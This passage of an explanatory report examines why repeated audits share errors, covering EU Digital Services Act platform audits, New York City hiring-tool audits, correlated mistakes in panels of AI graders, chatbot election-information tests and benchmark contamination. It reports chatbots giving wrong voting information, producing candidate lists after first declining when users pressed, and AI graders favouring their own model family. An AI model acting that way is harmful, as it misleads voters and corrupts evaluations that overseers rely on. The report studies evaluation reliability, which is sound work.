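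A change of auditor also makes it harder to tell whether the auditee has changed. The Florida results imply that if a restaurant's old inspector would find ten violations on a second visit, a new inspector would find between 11.3 and 11.8 in the same conditions, so the restaurant would seem to have become worse. The same ambiguity arises when an online platform changes its audit firm, as X did.

One solution is to have both the old and new auditors examine the same site in the year of the change, much as Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored the same batches of interviews. This requires one extra audit at each change. To find a bias that both auditors share, the operator still needs a back-check by someone with different incentives and methods or, for an AI auditor, a test on a system with known faults.

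## Yearly audits of online platforms and hiring tools

Large online services in the EU choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), including a yearly outside audit, apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search. These services use algorithms to recommend posts and to find illegal ones, so the DSA is one of the few laws that require such audits of deployed algorithmic systems.

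### What auditors check

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of these services must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks the service against each of its duties under the Act. Some duties are simple, such as naming a contact point for authorities, but others are open-ended. Article 34 requires a service to assess the "systemic risks" it creates, for example to elections, public health or children, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them.

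The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. The service publishes the report and must either carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these services, can use the audits as evidence but does not have to accept their conclusions.

The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot sell related advice to the service in the year before or after the audit. An auditor may audit the same service for up to ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat. These rules do not prevent a service from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient.

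In a Digital Services Act audit, a single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 11% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative in the first round of audits, and 84% of services received a negative overall opinion. In the second round, the figures were 6% and 83%. If a service had 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of a negative overall opinion would be 99%. A negative overall opinion will rarely change anyone's decision when most services receive one, so the conclusions on individual duties matter more.

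### Few auditors, and benchmarks set by the platforms

Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. If each firm has its own habits, its errors will recur across its clients. Suppose the 17 audits are used to estimate the services' average compliance, with errors the same size as in the earlier example of averaged scores (a bias of typically 6 points and a random error of typically 8). If the three firms have unrelated biases and divide the work about equally, the 17 audits give as much information as 6.3 independent ones. If the firms all follow the same guidance and so share one bias, they give only as much as 2.5.

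The services are another source of shared error because they set many of the audit benchmarks. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found almost no interpretations of the law by the auditors themselves. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires services to handle complaints without undue delay, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block.

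An auditor can measure compliance with such a benchmark perfectly and still be wrong about compliance with the law. If a court would allow only 48 hours for a complaint, but the benchmark allows the 60 that Facebook takes, Facebook will pass every year. This persistent bias comes from the service being audited, so replacing the auditor would not remove it if the new one used the same benchmark.

Auditors also did little testing. EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. If one report in ten received no confirmation, a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time, while 30 tests would miss it only 4% of the time. But if the auditor always logged in first, more tests would still miss a fault that affected only people without an account.

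### Different methods for the same duty

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers three sets of duties that concern algorithms:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not tell whether the setting worked throughout the year |
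| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the service identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", without giving figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
| Use no sensitive personal data to target advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested that the service blocked forbidden keywords |

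The Facebook and Instagram reports were almost identical in their methods and conclusions. YouTube's auditors came from the same firm but used different methods.

Although the methods differed, which would normally make shared errors less likely, they mostly checked whether a control existed. None measured how the recommendations or advertisements differed across many users over time. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. It found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok would still pass an audit that checked only whether it gave explanations.

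Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its tests, while the other services received positive ones despite similar difficulties. With only four reports and two audit firms, this pattern could partly reflect real differences between the services. The comparison also relies on public versions of the reports, which may leave out technical details. Still, the pattern shows that readers cannot take a positive conclusion as a sign of more thorough testing.

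As an alternative, Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users, having them behave in set ways and recording what the algorithm shows them. An auditor could repeat the test every year with the same simulated users, which would make changes easier to detect.

### Conclusions that auditors withhold

The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors to give no conclusion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating a duty. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the main duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on systemic risks. According to Holznagel's list, EY skipped 14 of Facebook's duties because of Commission investigations, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the duty to assess systemic risks for 18% of services.

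The gaps are probably not random, since the Commission has reason to investigate where it suspects a breach. Suppose a group of services has 100 duties, of which the Commission is investigating 20. The services have breached half of those 20, but only 5% of the other 80. The true breach rate is 14%, but auditors who skipped the 20 would report 5%, even if they judged every other duty correctly.

Auditors defend withholding opinions by saying that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. EY wrote that this evidence might contradict its findings, so it could not gather enough support for an opinion. Albert suggests that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them, and acknowledges that the duties on systemic risk are new and have no settled benchmarks.

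Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip a duty under investigation, and points out that a second opinion would be most useful on these duties. Auditors could remove confidential material from the public version of a report, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If someone else may have better evidence, auditors have a good reason to state how uncertain their conclusion is, but only a weak reason to withhold it. Their fear of being contradicted is better founded, since this happened to the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter).

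### X's change of auditor

Only two of the 19 services in the first round, X and AliExpress, had a different auditor in the second. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry guidance and gave conclusions on matters under investigation. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) includes negative conclusions on at least seven duties. The firm found, for example, that X had no established process for identifying deceptive design and had not properly assessed the risks of its recommendation systems.

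X carried out some of FTI's recommendations. Its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes fixing a contact page that did not lead authorities to the right form. X rejected other recommendations, including a call for more consistent enforcement against accounts with many followers. According to Albert, X also declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risks, partly because the Commission might disagree with FTI.

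X then hired BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten duties under investigation and no negative conclusion on any other. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, which makes it possible to compare some of the auditors' conclusions with those of the regulator:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
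| Four duties: report on moderation, report on suspensions and disputes, explain recommendations, protect minors | Negative | Not negative | No decision |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (34.2 and 35.1) | Negative | No conclusion | No decision |
| Avoid deceptive design (25.1) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements (39) | Not negative | No conclusion | Breach |
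| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

"Not negative" means positive or positive with comments. After the change, four of the seven negative conclusions became favourable, and BDO gave no conclusion on the other three.

X may have improved. It had promised, for instance, to add missing details about complaints to its next moderation report. But the results may instead differ because the auditor changed.

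Suppose a strict auditor correctly finds a breach, services fix 30% of such breaches within a year, and the next auditor never reports a breach that has been fixed. If the same strict auditor returns and misses 10% of the remaining breaches, a finding of no breach raises the chance that the service has fixed the problem from 30% to 81%. If a lenient auditor takes over and misses 60%, the same finding raises the chance only to 42%. A reader who does not know how lenient the new auditor is cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

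FTI and BDO never audited X for the same period, so their standards cannot be compared directly. FTI referred to suspensions of users who frequently post clearly illegal content. A year later, BDO recorded no cases in its ten-month period that triggered the duty to suspend such users, which suggests that the two firms counted events differently. BDO therefore checked only the design of X's process for this duty, as it did for 13 others. X (2025) replied that BDO had rated these 14 duties "positive with comments" and made no recommendations about them.

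The overall opinion did not show the change because it was negative both times. FTI based its opinion on failures it had found, while BDO based its opinion on the ten duties it had not judged. BDO wrote that without those ten, the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram also had many duties under investigation in that round, and their auditors gave no overall opinion.

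Albert sees X's move to BDO as a way to replace a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold its opinions. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Albert also notes that other EU laws require companies to change auditors regularly.

BDO said it lacked documents setting out the reasons for the Commission's investigation. However, X had received the Commission's written reasons in July 2024, more than a year before BDO finished its report, in preliminary findings on deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access. Confidentiality may have limited what X could share with BDO.

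### What the Commission's decision reveals about the first audit

FTI agreed with the Commission on one of the three breaches. X cited FTI's favourable conclusion on the advertising archive in its defence. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejects that argument, stating that the Commission need not accept an audit's outcome at face value. Other auditors were trying to avoid this kind of clash. If the Commission is right, FTI, widely regarded as the most critical auditor of the first round, was too lenient on two of the three duties.

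The archive shows how an auditor can find a problem and still reach a favourable conclusion. The DSA requires that other software be able to search the archive, but FTI got an error message when it tried this. FTI also wrote that ordinary users would find the search results too difficult to use. It still gave this part of the duty a conclusion of "positive with comments". The Commission used both observations as evidence against X, so FTI's observations were more useful than its conclusion.

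FTI also concluded that the archive contained the required information. The Commission relied on a French study that worked like the back-checks in Gujarat. The study recorded advertisements shown to 151 users and then looked for them in the archive, which contained only 52% of the advertisements in one sample and 58% in another. The Commission also found that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that its system could produce in 15.

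Three duties at one company are too few to estimate an auditor's error rate. They are also an unusual sample, since the Commission chose to investigate them. A regulator's decision is also an imperfect measure of the truth, because it depends on how the regulator reads the law, and a court may disagree.

### Results over several rounds

KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the fall in negative conclusions on individual duties between the first and second rounds as steady improvement. Most services kept the same auditor, so constant leniency would not affect the trend. But the second round included four new services, and the percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The three negative conclusions on X that BDO neither confirmed nor reversed dropped out of the count, which made the results look better.

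Results can also change sharply under the same auditor. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, but had the highest share of them in the second. Its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the Act, and KPMG then applied each conclusion to every duty within the article, so one negative conclusion could count several times. Only an independent check could show how much of the change was due to Wikipedia and how much to the audit.

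Services published the third round of reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable public library of audit reports that helps researchers compare companies and years. Albert's count of two changes of auditor covers only the first two rounds. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a code of conduct on disinformation became part of the audits in the third round, so simply comparing overall results across rounds would mix old duties with new ones.

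AliExpress, the other service that changed auditor, has since been fined €550 million under the DSA, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a review of the law, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it.

The audits will soon cover a general-purpose AI system. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The strictest rules began to apply to X four months after the Commission designated it. On the same schedule, they would apply to ChatGPT from about December 2026, and its first yearly audit would follow in 2027.

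### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires narrower yearly audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

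The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio. The calculation requires less judgement than an audit of systemic risks, but two auditors who receive the same incomplete data will still get the same wrong answer.

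In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were actual violations and included the one the department found, the department had detected about 6% of them.

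The true detection rate could be higher, because the Comptroller described the cases as potential violations, or lower, if both reviews missed some violations. The comparison still shows how much a second examination of the same companies can reveal when the first was weak, but it tested the city's enforcement rather than the accuracy of the bias audits.

### No record of the true value

Neither law requires anyone to check independently whether the auditor's conclusion was correct. Under the DSA, a service normally has one auditor for each period, so there are no pairs of audits from which to estimate the error correlation ρ. The Commission's decisions provide an outside check on a few duties, but they come years later and only where it suspected a problem.

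The ratios published in New York show that a tool selects some groups less often than others, but not which rejected candidates would have done the job well. Employers rarely find that out either, because they did not hire those candidates. An auditor could therefore calculate every ratio correctly without learning whether the tool treated equally qualified people differently.

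## Panels of AI models used as graders

An audit of an AI system may involve thousands of its answers, so auditors often use another AI model to grade them. Any errors the grader makes carry over into the audit. To reduce these errors, some evaluators take a majority vote among models from different companies, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. The verdicts of AI graders are easy to test on questions with known answers, unlike the conclusions of platform auditors.

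### A test of nine graders

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

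The average correlation between two models' errors on MNLI was 0.391. The nine graders were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of audits. Kohli also used RewardBench, where graders pick the better of two answers to a request, a task closer to what an auditor's grader does.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
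| Effective number of graders | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Expected accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 91%. An auditor who sent only the disputed items to human reviewers would have accepted 29 wrong verdicts.

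Rewording the instructions or reordering the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli estimates that a simulated panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli drew the panel's ten labels at random for each item. This removes any habit a real person would carry from one item to the next, so a real human panel could be worth less.

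### Allowing for difficult items

Graders might share errors because some items are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the hundred people disagreed. Within each group, Kohli measured how often each model mistook one label for another, then simulated models that made these mistakes independently. The 94% in the table comes from this simulation. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

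In another check, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which is roughly what difficulty alone would produce.

Both checks measure difficulty for people. An item that people find easy may still be hard for every model, and Kohli's method treats this as shared error. An auditor has little reason to distinguish such difficulty from shared error, because the panel is wrong either way.

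Some of the errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the group with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent graders on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Counting the votes differently

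Kohli tried other ways of combining the same votes. One gave more weight to the more accurate models. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimated each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. A method that used the correlations to set the weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

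Every model was wrong on 51 MNLI items, so no way of counting votes could have produced the right answers to those. The majority was wrong on about 280 items in total, so at least one model was right on about 229 of them. Recovering those answers would require identifying which model to trust on each item. The methods Kohli tried rely on each model's overall record, so seven reasonably accurate models that share a mistake still outvote the other two.

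Using only the best model would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 33% on AlphaNLI. But an auditor needs correct answers to find out which model is best. Kohli also identified the best model on the same items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy.

Other studies disagree about whether a panel beats its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with a panel of 21 grader configurations. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual grader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel that was clearly more accurate than its best member. It also found that a different type of model made many of the same errors as the language models.

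Newer methods try to account for the dependence between graders. *CARE* (2026) estimates the true quality of an answer together with hidden factors that affect several graders at once. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives less weight to agreement between graders that tend to fail together. According to Kohli, an earlier version of CARE reduced errors by up to 25%. Kohli expects such methods to face the same limit but did not test them, so the 11% figure does not apply to them.

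### Choosing different graders

Auditors can try to choose graders that make different errors, but such models may be hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models from different companies. Auditors who choose the most accurate graders may therefore get graders that make similar errors.

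In Kohli's panel, the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing model families helped more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

Lowering the correlation between models' errors may not prevent many shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from the internal activity of each of 15 models whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly.

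The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each grader is wrong. If two graders each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)ρ

Suppose two graders each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both graders. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each grader's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. An auditor may therefore gain more from using more accurate graders than from using graders whose errors are less correlated.

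Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The auditor asks two graders about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both graders accept both claims, they share an error. The check cannot detect graders that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Depending on the method and data, it caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors.

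Kohli's nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but a larger panel gave almost the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three datasets and found them worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. They also found that the panel could replace 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people when estimating how human opinion was split on each item, and 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by the variety of its errors. The figure of about two votes therefore applies to right and wrong answers, and the panel may be worth more to someone who wants to know how much people disagree.

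Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models ranked 15th or lower. This increased their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements and measured the improvement on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

An auditor who uses the average correlation between pairs of models to calculate the chance that a whole panel misses a fault could also underestimate it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

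### Correcting grades with human labels

Auditors can correct an AI grader's bias by having people check a random sample of its grades:

corrected score = AI grader's average over all answers + average difference between human and AI grades in the sample

Suppose a system responds safely in 90% of tests, and the grader correctly classifies 90% of the safe responses and 90% of the unsafe ones. The grader will label 82% of the responses safe (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The human-graded sample reveals the 8-point difference, but a small sample measures it imprecisely.

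In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how much human labeling AI grades can save. If *r* is the correlation between the AI's grades and the human ones, an unlimited supply of AI grades makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − *r*²) human labels used alone. In the example, *r*² is 0.39, so 610 human labels combined with unlimited AI grades give an estimate as precise as 1,000 human labels alone.

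"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" proves that *r*², the squared correlation between the AI grader's scores and human labels, cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader is no more accurate at grading than the system under test is at its task. The grader can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. Savings in the paper's experiments were usually smaller than that, and the exceptions involved graders that were stronger than the system under test.

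The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than the task. If the grader in the example were right 99% of the time, about 100 human labels would be enough. Some safety tests may meet this condition, since recognising a dangerous answer can be easier than answering well. An auditor would need to confirm that it holds for each kind of test.

A correction that works for one system may also be wrong for another. Kim and colleagues used each grader's own answers as the answer key and found that graders underrated stronger models and overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested graders from four model families and found that all four favoured their own. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of grader and system against correct answers.

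The human labels must not share the AI grader's errors. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because AI models had supplied some of its "correct" answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how strongly the reference labels' errors correlate with the graders'. The method works in simulations, but the two real panels Sunkavalli tried it on did not meet its assumptions.

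### From graders to successive audits

In the earlier example of two pass-or-fail audits, the pair reduced the operator's expected loss by 5.425 − 7.925ρ, or 5.4 when the auditors' errors are independent. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391 as ρ, the reduction is 2.3. This is only an illustration, because the example needs the correlation between two auditors' verdicts on whole systems, particularly between their misses when a system is faulty. Kohli's correlation is between two models' errors on single items.

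Graders' errors on single answers can be highly correlated when their errors in the overall score are not, or the reverse. Suppose a system gives 700 good answers and 300 bad ones. If two graders each pass 30 bad answers by mistake, with no overlap, they share no errors on single answers, but both report a score of 73% instead of 70%. If they instead pass the same 30 bad answers and fail the same 30 good ones, their errors on single answers are identical, but both report the correct score of 70%.

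In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three AI graders ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.989) but agreed much less about single answers (0.72). Much of their agreement on single answers came from using the same scoring guide. When each grader wrote its own guide, agreement was close to random.

Kohli measured dependence between different graders at one time, but did not test the dependence created when an auditor uses the same grader every year. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, came closer by running the same model several times on the same questions. They found error correlations between runs of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Taking the majority of five runs instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. However, these graders saw identical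 answers each time, whereas next year's audit would contain new answers from a changed system.

Repeated runs also don't reveal errors caused by the auditor's instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that rerunning a grader with a fixed prompt measures only the random variation in its output. If the wording makes the grader too lenient, it does so in every run. Measuring that effect requires trying several wordings.

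Keeping the same grader makes scores easier to compare from year to year, but the comparison is still not exact. If the system in the safety example improves from 90% to 95%, its reported score rises by only 4 points, from 82% to 86%. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, where the grader's own answers are the answer key and the systems correctly answer every question that the grader gets right. Any further improvement then lowers the reported score.

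Yang and colleagues warn that replacing the grader can change the score even when the answers stay the same. Unlike restaurant inspectors, AI graders can go back to last year's evidence, so an auditor who has kept the old answers can have the new grader mark them and measure how much stricter or more lenient it is than the old one.

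## Outside tests of chatbots and of the most capable models

Auditors who use unrelated graders can still share errors, because errors may also come from how they access the system, which questions they ask or which answers they count as correct. Some of these errors stay the same across audits, while others grow each time someone reuses the test or change when the developer updates the system.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

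*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Dewey Digital, the firm that ran the test, took its questions from the most common Google autocomplete searches and collected more than 150,000 answers covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

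In NPR's coverage of the results, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing went through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This interface lets software send questions straight to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface with those on the web and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

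If Anthropic is right, the error is a persistent bias that other auditors probably share, because typing thousands of questions into a website is slow and auditors have good reason to use the developer interface instead. The interface could plausibly cause outdated answers. Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed set of data and does not automatically know about later events, but can find current information when web search is on. A tester who left search off would get old deadlines that an ordinary user might never see.

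The nonprofit's comparison is a sensible check because it changes only the route:

error rate through the interface − error rate on the web = effect of the interface + random error

How much the comparison proves depends on the number of answers. If Claude's error rate on the web were really 10%, about the same as ChatGPT's measured rate, a hundred answers by each route would almost certainly reveal the gap. If the interface added only 5 percentage points to the error rate, the nonprofit would need about 700 answers by each route to distinguish the effect clearly from chance. A comparison of a few hundred answers could therefore rule out the interface as the main cause of Claude's errors, but it could miss a small bias. A mistake in the nonprofit's list of correct deadlines would affect both routes equally, so the comparison could not detect it.

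Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to requests for voting advice. A tester using the developer interface might not see the effect. Two routes that gave comparable answers in October could differ by the next election, so auditors need to repeat the comparison at each audit.

### Different questions and definitions

Other testers reported higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a May study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The lower October figure doesn't establish that chatbots improved rapidly, because the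 studies used different questions and counted different things as errors. For example, an answer that leaves out a deadline but states nothing false is incomplete, but it could pass the nonprofit's test.

Audit results also depend on how many times the auditor asks. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which included telling the chatbot that the user was in a hurry, four of them produced lists of candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. Auditors who each asked only once would miss this behaviour, however many of them there were. OpenAI objected that NPR had tried to provoke a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. The objection is fair if the result is used to estimate how often chatbots recommend candidates, but the result is still evidence that they can.

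Auditors who test only in English also miss the same failures in other languages. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Auditors can also pick up errors from the same sources as the chatbots. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. The mistakes often came from websites with incorrect information that also appeared to be partly AI-generated. An auditor who checks an answer by searching the web may find the same website and mark the answer correct. An AI grader with web search could do the same, which would make graders' errors more correlated.

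### Test questions that lose value with use

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of software problems from real open-source projects. An AI system writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Developers used the benchmark for years to compare their models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

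These two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a system could solve 70% of similar new problems, and faulty tests reject one correct solution in ten. The system also reproduces the published solution to any problem it saw in training, and that solution always passes. An auditor uses the same problems four times, and each time the developer has trained the latest version on more of them:

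| Audit | Problems seen in training | Reported score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 63% | −7 |
| Second | 10% | 67% | −3 |
| Third | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| Fourth | 40% | 78% | +8 |

The score rises by 15 points although the system is no better at solving new problems. The third audit is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel.

The faulty tests alone would cause a fairly stable bias, like that of the badly mounted strain gauge. Training on the problems causes a bias that grows in one direction, so it fits neither of Ali and colleagues' models, in which the bias is either constant or drawn anew for each audit. Subtracting one year's score from the next does not remove this bias, and more audits with the same problems make it worse. In the earlier example of averaged scores, random error typically put the difference between two audits off by 11.3 points. A bias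 that grew by 3 points a year would add 12 points of false improvement between the first audit and the fifth. Asking more of the same questions would reduce the random error but make the false improvement look more convincing.

Engineers can already allow for sensor drift, as Giordano and colleagues do in their method for checking monitoring systems. But a sensor usually drifts whether or not anyone publishes its readings, while a set of test questions loses value because people publish it, discuss it and train models on it. Auditors can therefore slow this loss by keeping the questions secret. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, uses a secret key to generate its questions, and its creators score models on request. However, an auditor who sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

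Another approach is to replace the questions. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark designed for regular updates, warns that a fixed set of tasks can leak into models' training data and can stop distinguishing between models as they improve. Each update requires new checks of the reference solutions and scoring rules, and a record of which version produced each result. New questions may also be slightly easier or harder than the old ones, which adds a new bias and makes scores less comparable.

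An auditor could test a system on both old and new problems in the same year. In the example, the system would score 78% on the old problems and 63% on new ones with equally faulty tests. The 15-point gap would be an estimate of how much training on the old problems had inflated the score, but it would be reliable only if the new problems were as difficult as the old ones. Comparing the scores would not reveal the 7-point error from the faulty tests, because that error affects both.

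A second audit firm that used the same public problems would get the same inflated score. If the operator took the matching scores as confirmation, the second audit would do more harm than good.

### Errors in the answer key

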